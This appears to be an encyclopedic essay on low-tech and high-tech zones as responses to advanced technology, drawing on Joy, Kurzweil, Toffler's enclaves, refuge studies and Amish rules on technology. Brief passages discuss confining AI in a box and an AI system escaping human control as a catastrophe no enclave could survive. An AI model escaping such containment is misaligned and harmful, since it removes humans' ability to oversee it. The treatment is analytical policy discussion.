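# Restricting Advanced Technology by Region: Low-Tech Zones as a Way of Living Alongside Powerful Systems

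## What it means to restrict technology by place

Restricting a technology by place means allowing it in some places and forbidding or limiting it in others. Cities do this when they close a street to cars. Old Order Amish communities do it when they reject machines that their neighbors use. Some writers have proposed doing it on a much larger scale, so that people who do not want to live with powerful machines would have somewhere to go. The futurist Alvin Toffler suggested in 1970 that societies set up communities where change would come slowly, and later authors have proposed reserving parts of the Earth, or all of it, for ordinary humans.

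A *low-tech zone* is a place where people deliberately keep out or limit some technology that is used elsewhere. "Low" is relative, so a town with a hospital, tractors and electric light is still a low-tech zone if it bans data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. A *high-tech zone* is a place to which a government or treaty confines an advanced technology, or where the law allows the technology but bans it in the surrounding area.

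AI has made the question practical. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-open problems solved with AI since September. Less visibly, AI now runs in cars, communications and automation, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), and many local governments have banned data centers and other infrastructure behind it. Also in November, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than any human at almost all mental tasks. The mayor then announced a veto.

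### Keeping out and keeping in

A boundary can keep a technology out of a place, as an Amish settlement's rules do, or keep it inside one, as when a government allows work on dangerous germs only in sealed laboratories. The two kinds of boundary differ in who has a reason to break them and in the consequences of a breach.

A *leak* is anything restricted that crosses a zone's boundary, such as a device, a signal, a seed or a network service. In a village that keeps out smartphones, the people who guard the boundary live inside it and mostly want it there. If somebody brings in a phone, nobody outside is worse off and the elders can take it away, so the village can live with a few leaks a year. Leaks are more dangerous on an island to which a treaty confines some hazardous kind of research. The people there built the laboratories to produce something, and they will want to sell it, publish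 it or use it elsewhere. If what gets out can copy itself, people on the island and everywhere else may not survive a single leak.

Computer scientists have considered the keeping-in problem on the scale of a single machine rather than an island. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans across a wide range of tasks. One proposal, "AI boxing", is to confine the system to an environment where it cannot communicate with the outside without permission. They report the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that a perfectly sealed box would be useless, because an AI must have some effect on people to be worth building, and even watching it lets some information out. Sotala and Yampolskiy still recommended boxing as a first line of defense against weaker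 systems, but warned that it could give research teams a false sense of security.

A whole region would face the same problem. If no medicine, design or advice ever left a high-tech zone, the outside world would have little reason to tolerate it, but every permitted export might let something else out too. In practice, a boundary meant to keep technology in has to let some things through, and somebody has to decide which.

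### Banning it everywhere

An alternative to restricting a technology by place is *relinquishment*, giving it up everywhere. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for it in the magazine *Wired* (Joy 2000). He worried about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) because their products might one day reproduce themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. He first considered two other options. Humans could leave Earth, but someone would be responsible for the people left behind, and the dangers might well follow the emigrants. Engineers could build shields against each technology, but he judged that the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He concluded that the only realistic course was to limit development of the most dangerous technologies by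 limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons are very hard to invent but very easy to copy, so the country was safer if it never invented them. Joy admitted that his own case was harder. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons programs because atomic tests release measurable radioactivity and military work was reasonably easy to tell apart from civilian work. A genetics laboratory doing forbidden work may look just like one doing permitted work, and checking would mean intruding on privacy and trade secrets on a scale nobody had tried.

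The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's fears but rejected the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology could not be shut down like a single project because it results from a general trend toward smaller components, which many groups are pursuing for different reasons. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave it to the least responsible people, and deprive millions of cancer patients of future treatments. In a competitive world, he wrote, a ban would also be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations."

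Kurzweil wanted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One proposed guideline was that nanotechnologists not build devices that can reproduce in a natural environment. Another rule would ban self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. A machine would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which could deny the request. These bans forbid much less than Joy's, but they still apply to the whole planet. Restriction by place instead limits where a ban applies, and it can forbid a great deal within that area.

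In a survey fifteen years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the historical record and rejected relinquishment. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered several precedents for it: China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently turned away from the pesticide DDT, from CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and from genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, American farmers widely grow modified crops, and DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. They concluded that no general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI had ever been "successfully relinquished for good."

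That verdict is hard to fault on its own terms, but three of McKibben's five examples are cases of restriction by place, not relinquishment. China, Japan and the countries that refused modified crops each gave up a technology within their own borders while people elsewhere went on using it. Japan's eventual rearmament shows that its restriction was not permanent, but leaves open what the restriction achieved while it lasted.

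Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, answer this verdict in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that governments hold back technologies all the time. Private companies may not enrich uranium without oversight, however useful cheap energy would be, and every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. A ban on advanced AI research could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone. None of this contradicts the 2015 survey, because uranium enrichment continued under supervision. But it does weaken the inference that because no one has ever abandoned a technology this general, no one can stop this particular part of it.

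### Leaving it free everywhere

At the other extreme, governments could leave a technology alone and let each person decide whether to use it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy on the website Extropy.org, comes close to this position and calls Joy's thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic". Kurzweil did not go that far, since he also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, but his points about sick people and economic growth are the main reasons for leaving a technology unrestricted.

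People who dislike a technology find it harder to avoid as everyone else adopts it. A man who refuses to own a car in a city built for cars still breathes the exhaust and waits at the crossings, and the nearest grocer may have moved to the highway. Joy quoted Henry David Thoreau's line, "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us." The man wants a street without cars, but he cannot get that by himself. It takes a group with control over some territory, which is why the proposals concern places and not only personal habits.

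### Harms of use and harms of existence

How much a low-tech zone can do for its members depends on the kind of harm they fear.

Some harms come from living with a technology. Phones interrupt dinner, machines do work that people took pride in, and cameras record the street. People can escape these *harms of use* by keeping the technology out of the place where they live, and its widespread use in a city two hundred miles away makes little difference to them.

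Other harms come from the technology existing anywhere. Joy's essay quotes a warning by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler about artificial "bacteria" that could spread on the wind like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Abstaining from the technology would not protect a village from *harms of existence* like this one.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, drew a closely related distinction between local solutions, which affect only one AI system (for example, by giving it good values or confining it), and global solutions, which affect any AI that anyone might build anywhere. They observed that most proposals for making AI safe are local, and that a local solution cannot settle the outcome by itself because other people may build systems without it. It needs some means of spreading, such as an international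 agreement or a first AI powerful enough to prevent any others. Sotala and Yampolskiy had called it "frequently forgotten" that making some AGIs safe is not enough if the others can still do great damage.

"Local" here refers to one machine, not one district, so applying the idea to zones is an analogy, though a good one. A town without AI, like a laboratory with one well-behaved AI, cannot control what happens in other laboratories. Turchin and colleagues also noticed that one group can speed up AI development on its own by gathering researchers in one place, whereas slowing it down takes cooperation across the world. The analogy fails in one respect, which favors the zones. A local safety measure falls short because it was meant to protect everyone, but people who set up a low-tech zone may only want a quieter life for themselves, and a local solution is enough for that.

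The two kinds of harm differ most in the case of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone dies. On that view, a low-tech zone might make life pleasant in the meantime, but it wouldn't protect its residents. Others doubt that the danger is so close. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium, then sets out the opposite possibility, that a system able to do such mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. The value of a low-tech zone depends partly on which view is right, and its residents can't affect that.

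Harm that spreads through trade falls between the two. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, described how engines displaced British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed. A community that refuses AI could likewise fail to earn enough to live on if it depends on selling things that AI makes more cheaply elsewhere. It would be safer, though probably poorer, if it grew its own food and sold little to outsiders.

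### Why place looks like a compromise

Compared with these alternatives, restriction by place is attractive because research continues somewhere while people who share Joy's unease get somewhere to live. The cancer patients in Kurzweil's argument still get their treatments, and nobody has to inspect every laboratory on Earth. Joy wrote that the future would be far less dangerous if humans could agree, as a species, on what they wanted, but a zone needs only the agreement of the people in it, and perhaps of the government above them. Even Hughes's complaint that banned technologies move to other countries loses its force, since the plan allows for this.

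The compromise has drawbacks, though. A zone that keeps a technology out gives no protection against harms the technology can cause anywhere once it exists. A zone that keeps it in could give some protection, but only if nobody builds the same thing outside. Ensuring that would take the worldwide policing that made relinquishment look hopeless. Kurzweil also conceded that the good and bad parts of technology are deeply entangled. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy, so a low-tech zone that wants antibiotics and scanners will have to buy them from people who live without its restrictions.

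Three questions help in judging a zone, and the first is who enforces the boundary. It may be the members themselves, a national government, or hardly anyone. A higher government may also have the power to override a local rule, which is called *pre-emption*. In Bloomington, enforcement became an issue before the ban could take effect. Mayor Kerry Thomson objected that the city had no clear way to identify violations and might have to monitor private digital activity to find them, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

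Some residents of a zone may not have consented to its rule. They may have voted against it or moved in without knowing about it, and children born there never chose it. For them, the *right to leave* is especially important, and they must be free to move out in practice as well as in law. Consent also matters in the reverse case, where a technology is confined to one place, because the people who live there bear the harm if it goes wrong.

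The last question is whether the zone can survive competition from neighbors who are richer or stronger because they kept the technology. Turchin and colleagues warned that if large countries froze a technology, others could exploit the freeze. Military force is one way to do so. Turchin and colleagues also remarked that market forces can destroy traditional cultures more effectively than weapons do. Markets can have this effect from outside the zone if young people inside can see what their cousins elsewhere earn.

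## Toffler's 1970 proposal for slow communities and test communities

Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* describes an illness, the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He coined the term by analogy with culture shock, but unlike a traveler, someone whose own country is changing too fast can't recover by going home. He expected millions of psychologically normal people in rich countries to become less and less able to cope. The speed of change worried him more than its direction, so his slow communities are mainly places where less changes, and they are low-tech zones because new machines are a large part of that change.

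### Enclaves of the past

The proposal takes up a page or two of chapter 17, among ideas such as crisis counseling and halfway houses. Toffler called for "enclaves of the past", communities that deliberately limit turnover, novelty and choice. His examples were the Amish villages of Pennsylvania and two towns that re-create history for visitors, Williamsburg in Virginia and Mystic in Connecticut. The two towns were imperfect examples, because their visitors pass through quickly and a person with future shock would need to stay for weeks, months or even years.

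Toffler wanted an enclave to be selectively cut off from the surrounding society. It would have few cars. Newspapers would come out weekly, and radio and television would broadcast for a few hours a day, if at all. But emergency services such as health care would be as good as advanced technology could make them. The larger society would subsidize the enclave, and might even pay people not to use the latest goods.

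Toffler had two other reasons for wanting such places, besides relief from the pace of change. One was teaching. Children from outside might spend a few months in a simulated feudal village, working as children did centuries ago, and teenagers might have to work for a time in the mill of an early industrial town. Adults could make a career of "being" Shakespeare or Benjamin Franklin, eating and sleeping as they had.

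Toffler also argued for enclaves as insurance, because a larger society changing very rapidly might make a catastrophic mistake that it could not undo. He imagined a food additive that spreads widely and then turns out to act like thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He could also conceive of accidents that sterilized or killed whole populations. Having more enclaves would improve the chance that somebody would be left "to pick up the pieces."

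These purposes conflict. Relief and teaching require tired office workers and schoolchildren to come and go, while insurance requires the enclave to be closed to outsiders. If the additive takes ten years to cause harm, a man who moved to the enclave last spring has already eaten it for nine, so he can't serve as insurance against it.

### Places for trying the future

Toffler also wanted "enclaves of the future", where people could get used to a new life before it began, much as astronauts and pilots already trained in simulated cockpits. A family about to move could watch films of its new street and school, and he expected better simulations to add touch and smell one day. Whole families might visit what he called museums of the future.

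Two chapters later, Toffler made a more ambitious proposal for "high-novelty communities", which the public might subsidize. Volunteers there would try out advanced drugs, power sources, vehicles, cosmetics and appliances while researchers studied the effects. He pointed out that corporations routinely test whether a product works and whether it will sell, but hardly anyone later studies how it affected the people who bought it. Such a community is a temporary high-tech zone, since its boundary only has to hold until the researchers know enough to release the invention or block it.

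A test town would catch some harms and miss others. Suppose 5,000 volunteers take a new drug that severely injures one user in 10,000. There is about a 61% chance that none of them is injured, so the drug would probably pass. If 100 million people then took it, about 10,000 would be injured. The town could also miss slow harms, since, as Toffler noted, the effects of DDT may not show for years. Other effects appear only when nearly everyone has adopted a technology. He gave the example of the car, which is widely thought to have changed the shape of cities and moved the shops. A few thousand test drivers could never have revealed those changes. Volunteers for a life of constant novelty are also probably the people who mind it least, so the test would tend to understate future shock, the harm he most wanted to prevent.

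Testing something that can spread by itself in an ordinary town amounts to releasing it. Toffler, writing about dams and not about germs or machines, argued that an intrusion on nature should not take place if it is too big and sudden for anyone to monitor and correct its effects. Egypt's Aswan Dam might slowly fill the soil with salt, but engineers could watch for that and prevent it. Toffler would not allow a plan to flood the interior of Brazil until someone could monitor the results and had emergency measures ready. By the same rule, the self-copying machines that frightened Joy should never go to a test town.

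### Putting numbers on the insurance

Suppose 1% of a country's 100 million people live in enclaves, and an additive that sterilizes everyone who eats it gets into all the food outside. The million people in the enclaves could still have children, provided that none of the food got in, whereas without the enclaves nobody in the country could. The enclaves would make no difference against a germ that travels on the wind and kills everyone it reaches, inside and out.

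More generally, let *N* be the population, *e* the share living in enclaves, *a* the fraction of outsiders harmed and *b* the fraction of enclave residents harmed. If the enclave residents would otherwise have run the same risk as everybody else, the enclaves increase the number of unharmed people by

*e* × *N* × (*a* − *b*).

The expression in brackets is the important part because an enclave is useful as insurance only to the extent that its people escape harm that affects their neighbors.

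| Harm | Outsiders harmed | Enclave residents harmed | Unharmed without enclaves | Unharmed with enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, kept out of the enclaves | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 million |
| Additive, reaching some enclave kitchens | 100% | 30% | 0 | 700,000 |
| Germ on the wind | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Additive that some outsiders avoid or tolerate | 90% | 0% | 10 million | 10.9 million |

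In the last row, the enclaves save 900,000 people from harm, but the country would have recovered without them. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, gave three conditions that a purpose-built refuge must meet. The catastrophe has to happen, the people inside have to survive it, and they must be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not. The enclaves fail the second condition in the case of the germ and the third in the case of the weaker additive.

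Beckstead also noted that some accidental refuges already exist. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to survive without modern infrastructure, and they would never have eaten the additive. That weakens the case for paying for new enclaves to save the species, though he thought such peoples might be less likely to rebuild an industrial civilization. Enclave residents who had grown up with schools and machines might do better.

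Toffler was right to want many enclaves. If there are ten and each has an even chance of letting the additive in, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. This assumes that they fail independently, but enclaves that buy flour from the same mill may all fail on the same day.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities of a successful refuge. Toffler's enclaves would have little of either, because they would depend on outside money and modern emergency medicine. The medicine is a particular weakness, since thalidomide was itself a medicine. Toffler deliberately allowed emergency medicine in, so a vaccine or emergency drug with a hidden defect would reach the enclaves too.

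Even whole countries find self-sufficiency hard. Jehn (2026), arguing that a local commune is a poor way to survive the collapse of society, cites research showing that New Zealand produces the ingredients for none of its ten most used medicines. A village that lost its trading partners would be worse off. But the additive would not cause that kind of collapse, at least at first, because sterilized people would go on running farms and drug factories for decades. The enclaves would have time to learn how to run their own. The insurance works best against a slow disaster like this, since an accident that killed the outsiders in a week would leave no time to learn.

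### Which AI risks an enclave would cover

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compiled the evidence on general-purpose AI with the help of more than 100 experts. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the report's three risk categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last including effects on jobs and human autonomy. These categories group risks by how they arise, so judging an enclave requires regrouping them by whom they affect.

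Some harms from AI would mostly stay with the people who use it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions false information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, which can hurt users who accept them without checking. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking, which is the closest match to the food additive. If that effect turned out to be severe and lasting, which the early findings are far from showing, a community that had never used the tools would still have people who were used to thinking without them. But if the enclave's hospital used AI, as a hospital with the most advanced technology presumably would, bad medical advice could reach patients who had never used a computer.

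An AI system that escaped human control would be a harm of existence. Beckstead put runaway AI among the "overkill" catastrophes, in which a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. Toffler's insurance argument therefore supports later proposals to reserve land, or the whole Earth, for ordinary humans only if somebody has already made superintelligence safe.

A disease that criminals designed with AI's help could also reach everyone. Isolation might save some people, but giving up AI would not. In *No Place to Hide*, which summarizes a review of 152 documents on surviving global catastrophes, Jehn reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during Covid-19, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. An island full of data centers might therefore fare better in an epidemic than a low-tech village on a main road.

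It is harder to say whether a low-tech zone would protect people from cyberattacks. If attackers use AI to bring down the electricity grid, people who have never used AI lose power too. Doing without the grid would protect a village, and the same review found that low reliance on complex technology and long supply chains was the most direct protection against a collapse of infrastructure. Farms that use little fertilizer or fuel would probably keep up their harvests. But Jehn notes that small farms of this kind produce less food in the first place, and after a disaster that blocked sunlight, a large industrial base would be an advantage because factories could make substitute foods. Giving up the same things can't prepare a village for every disaster, and a ban on AI alone would prepare it for few of them.

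Against job losses that arrive through trade, the subsidy would help for as long as outsiders kept paying it.

### Choosing technologies for a whole society

Toffler mentioned the Amish as an example of places where history is "partially frozen", not as people who choose their technologies well. "Partially frozen" was inaccurate, because Amish practices change over time, as Kelly (2010) points out in *What Technology Wants*. The Amish adopt new technologies selectively and at their own rate, as a later section describes.

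Toffler's call for technological advance "on a selective basis only" comes in chapter 19 and concerns entire societies. He did not want to slow them to the pace of an enclave, and wrote that turning away from technology would be "not only stupid but immoral" when billions of people were still poor. He wanted a society to ask how an invention would affect four things before releasing it: the environment, social life, people's values, and the pace of change itself. A public "technology ombudsman" would investigate complaints and could sue. Companies would study the consequences of their own products, and where that failed, a government agency might ask a court to delay an invention until the public had discussed it. He meant these controls to apply to the spread of inventions, not to research, and they would not create separate places for people to live.

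Ten years later, in *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) thought he saw a movement forming around such ideas. The book divided history into a first wave of farming, a second of industry and a third that was just beginning, with computers and genetic engineering among its technologies. Toffler called the movement's members "techno-rebels". They included nuclear engineers, biochemists and physicians as well as millions of ordinary citizens, and he distinguished them from the Luddites, who wrecked textile machines in Nottingham in 1811. He placed them between industrialists who would build anything that worked or sold and a small group of romantics who, he remarked, spoke "from the vantage point of a full belly" and wanted to return to medieval crafts.

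The techno-rebels wanted experts to screen new technologies for harm, dangerous ones to be redesigned or blocked, and ordinary people to have a say in these decisions. The part of their program closest to a low-tech zone was "appropriate technology", meaning small-scale tools that provide decent jobs, pollute little and produce for local use. Such tools could be quite advanced. One of Toffler's examples was the airship, which industry had passed over but which modern fabrics might make useful for carrying freight in places without roads. Toffler also puts more weight in this book than in the earlier one on the harm of changing too slowly. He scorned the medieval romantics, though in 1970 he had wanted to subsidize a feudal village. The two positions are compatible, because he was happy for some people to live in the past as long as everyone else did not have to join them.

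### Who would run the enclaves

Slaughter (2001), in *From future shock to social foresight*, found a gap in Toffler's book between "the power of the vision and the poverty of means." Slaughter was criticizing Toffler's social proposals in general, but the criticism fits the enclaves well.

Toffler did not say who would choose the residents. If future shock was as common as he believed, far more than 1% of the population might apply. A doctor would admit the most distressed applicants and send them home when they felt better, while someone who saw the communities as insurance would want healthy young farmers who meant to stay for life.

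Toffler also wrote that cars and broadcasts should be limited without saying who would turn back cars at the boundary or what would happen to a resident with a hidden television. The enclaves have no equivalent of the ombudsman and courts in chapter 19. Slaughter also objected that Toffler blamed rapid change on "technology" and overlooked the people and organizations with the power to develop and market it. An enclave would have to deal with those organizations directly, because companies would have a reason to sell restricted products there.

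Paying each of the million residents in the example $10,000 a year would cost $10 billion, or about $101 for each person outside. If 10% of the population moved in, the cost would rise to $100 billion, or about $1,111 for each of the 90 million people left outside. Some of those people would be working long hours to support neighbors who had opted out of the economy but still relied on its ambulances. Toffler wrote that nobody should deride the enclaves, but taxpayers might do so anyway if the catastrophe they had paid to guard against never came. They might also demand inspections to make sure that residents were giving up what they were paid to give up, which would give the government control of the boundary. If a new government stopped the payments, residents would have to earn a living from the society they had left, with skills several decades out of date.

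## How Old Order Amish communities decide which technology to allow

The Amish are a Christian group who trace their church to Jakob Ammann, a religious reformer in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, and whose ancestors came to Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. Unlike Toffler's enclaves, which were a plan, Old Order Amish communities have practiced *selective adoption* for about a century, deciding case by case which technologies to accept and for which uses. Nobody pays them to do without cars or turns cars back at the edge of their villages.

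### The district and its rules

The church district makes most of the decisions. It is a congregation of about 20 to 40 households that worship in one another's homes, usually with a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, a 2015 article on cell phones in Amish churches, writes that the Amish have no headquarters that could issue a ruling, though districts pay attention to the opinions of neighboring districts because they want to stay on good terms. Rules therefore differ from place to place, and almost any general statement about "the Amish" has exceptions.

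Each district has an *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a set of rules on dress, leisure, media and machines. Members rarely write the rules down and instead learn them mainly by living under them. The Young Center's *Regulations*, a summary by researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, reports that Old Order churches forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, to draw electricity from public power lines, or to attend high school. Members affirm their district's Ordnung together twice a year, before the spring and fall communion services.

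People come under these rules by choosing baptism, usually as young adults. They promise to obey the Ordnung, knowing that the church may discipline or even excommunicate them if they don't. In most of the stricter churches, members shun anyone who is excommunicated, even a brother or daughter. The media scholar Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, calls the effects potentially devastating. Most cases don't reach excommunication. Nolt says that someone who tests the limits with a new gadget may continue for months or years before the church asks him to stop.

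### Trying a device before ruling on it

Communities usually answer a new technology with "not yet" at first, and anyone who wants to change the Ordnung has to argue for the change. But the twice-yearly review mostly reaffirms old customs, so members have some freedom to experiment with things that no custom covers.

In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, describes a typical experiment. An enthusiast, whom he calls Ivan, asks the bishop for permission to try a technology. The bishop agrees, provided that Ivan will give it up if it doesn't help him or if it hurts others. Ivan's family, neighbors and church leaders then watch what happens, and the bishop can still say no years later. Elders ruled against credit cards after such a trial because some farmers overspent and fell into debt, and their relatives had to help them recover.

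Bishops can't change the rules alone. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, although all the leaders are men. But the bishop manages the agenda of the members' meeting, so he can delay a vote on a change he dislikes or ignore a change that is already spreading. Members also hold back from adopting technology on their own. An Amish deli owner who longed for accounting software told Michigan Public (2013) that a person should be neither the first in the neighborhood to adopt something nor the last.

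Members judge a technology by its effect on the community. According to Nolt, they think the main danger of technology is that it can make people independent of each other. A family with cars tends to scatter, even though a car is not wicked in itself. Someone who hires a driver has to arrange and pay for the trip, and still relies on another person. Many rules therefore allow members to use a technology but not own it.

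The rules also depend on where the technology is used. Schools have the least, often just a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes have somewhat more, and the rules are looser still in barns, in workshops and on distant building sites. The table gives common arrangements, though no district has to follow them.

| Technology | What many districts allow | What they usually forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Riding with a hired driver | Owning one |
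| Electricity | Batteries, solar panels or a generator | A connection to the public grid |
| Telephone | A shared booth outdoors | A telephone in the house |
| Engine | Driving a baler that horses pull | Pulling the baler with a tractor |
| Internet | A computer at the public library | A computer at home |

### The telephone at the end of the lane

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones much as their neighbors did. Gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones together. The church had decided that a telephone call removes the expressions, gestures and silences that people rely on when they talk face to face.

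Some calls were still useful, so groups of families put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. The walk, especially in bad weather, discouraged chatting but not urgent calls. Later, business owners moved their phones closer to their shops. They could do this because many districts banned telephones in the house without specifying how far away they had to be. Nolt found advertisements listing 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the time to call, when the owner would be standing by an outdoor phone.

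Building contractors began using cell phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Kelly heard that the first to ask permission were two ministers who also worked as contractors. Their bishops suggested leaving the phones in their drivers' vans, so that each van would serve as a mobile phone booth. Nolt thinks most Amish communities would gradually have accepted cell phones if the devices had remained simple telephones. But the phones gained cameras and text messaging and then, especially after 2007, fast access to the internet, which the churches had already rejected. They were also small enough to hide. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster County that nobody consistently makes good choices alone, and that a phone with internet access hides those choices from everyone else.

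One settlement that Ems studied developed a replacement called the black-box phone for the about 100 construction crews that left every day and needed to make calls. The device connects a landline phone to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is deliberately awkward to carry, the crew shares it, and it can't send texts or open a website. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had accepted a similar wireless phone, and the members there who owned cell phones had given them up.

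### The tractor at the barn

A farmer who owns a tractor for plowing may start driving it to town like a car. Some churches let farmers use a tractor at the barn to power other machines, but not in the fields. Others allow tractors in the fields if they have steel wheels, which make them unpleasant to drive on a road. Still others let an engine power a machine but not move it, so a diesel engine runs the baler while horses pull it.

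Keeping the horses also limits how long people work. An Amish bishop in Illinois told Nolt that when a horse gets tired, the farmer has to stop, whereas a tractor could go on all day.

Kelly visited an Amish furniture factory where a diesel engine compressed air into a large tank, and pipes carried the air to saws, sanders and drills. Amish mechanics also convert kitchen appliances to run on compressed air, for example by replacing the electric motor in a blender with an air-powered one.

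Old Order Amish communities that use compressed air in place of electricity object mainly to the public grid. A house with an outlet in every room is ready for any new appliance, so according to Nolt the family has in effect already decided to accept it. Compressed air leaves more of that decision open. Peaceful Societies, summarizing research by Jameson Wetmore, quotes a minister as saying that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor.

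Steel wheels and air hoses physically limit what a machine can do, so nobody has to keep checking on the owner. This method works less well when a device has many uses. Some districts let businesses attach an inverter to a diesel engine to get ordinary household current for adding machines. The same current could power a television or a computer, and only the rule would prevent that.

### A boundary around people

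An Amish settlement differs from a low-tech zone in the usual sense because its rules apply to church members rather than to everyone in an area. Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county, yet only about half of its residents are Amish, according to California Insider's *Simpler Life Remains the Draw of Ohio Low-Tech Superstore*. The church district has no authority over their non-Amish neighbors, who may own trucks and computers.

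This means the church needs no power over outsiders and no special zoning, and members who move can take their rules with them. But it also keeps temptation close, and a teenager who wants to watch television may only have to cross the road.

Enforcement depends heavily on what people can see. Anyone passing by can spot a car in the yard or a wire running to the house, but a cell phone is easier to hide. When Kelly asked a buggy maker's teenage son whether the Amish would accept cell phones, the boy pulled one out of his overalls and said he needed it for the volunteer fire department.

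The boundary does nothing against harms of existence, and it doesn't keep the neighbors' cars off the roads that Amish buggies use.

### How well the rules have lasted

About 421,200 Amish people lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). They belonged to 3,285 districts, up from 200 in 1951. The center says the population doubles about every 20 years. At the average growth rate since 2017, doubling would take 22 years. At the latest annual rate of 2.5%, or 10,245 people, it would take 28 years, but a single year's estimate is too rough to establish that growth has slowed.

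Almost all Amish population growth comes from births. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff used church directories covering roughly 90% of the Amish population and found only 154 converts in nearly a century, not counting people from closely related churches, according to Amish America's *Study*. Their data mainly cover 2002 to 2011, so they provide little evidence of how well the churches keep young people who grew up around smartphones.

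The population figures are also biased, because the Young Center counts only groups that use horses and buggies. When a church adopts cars, its members drop out of the count, even if they still call themselves Amish. This could soon matter in Lancaster County, where several new factions have formed, some much more permissive than others. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) points out that the county's total could fall significantly if any of them took up motor vehicles. The figures are therefore good evidence that a growing number of people live without owning cars, but they don't reliably show how many churches have begun to allow them.

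In Ohio, the strictest Amish churches lost the fewest young people. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order 86%, and the New Order, which is more relaxed about technology, 60%. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues used a 2010 directory to study the age structure of the same three groups in Holmes County. They found signs of rapid growth in the two stricter groups and hardly any in the New Order.

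A church that bans more machines will not necessarily keep more of its children, because the groups also differ in other ways. Leaving a New Order church is easier, for example, because its members do not shun those who go, according to a former member in Amish Heritage's *Who are the New Order Amish?* The Wenger Mennonites, a related group who also travel by horse and buggy, allow steel-wheeled tractors in the fields and telephones and electricity at home, Young Center (2026) reports. Yet they typically keep at least 95% of their young people, according to Penn State University Press. They firmly prohibit cars, and their church began when about fifty people broke away from one that had accepted cars.

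A high retention rate is a poor measure of how much members like the technology rules, because they have reasons to stay that have little to do with technology. Mennonite World Review mentions the security of knowing the community will meet one's basic needs. Leaving can also be hard for someone whose schooling ended after eighth grade, which the Supreme Court has allowed for Amish children since *Wisconsin v. Yoder* in 1972.

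### From farms to small businesses

The Amish have kept most of these rules while giving up much of the farming life that the rules once protected, partly because of pressure on land. Ericksen (1980) described how population growth and higher land prices were already straining the Lancaster settlement. Nolt told The McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn* that most Amish people no longer farm, and that farming is still the majority occupation in only a few settlements.

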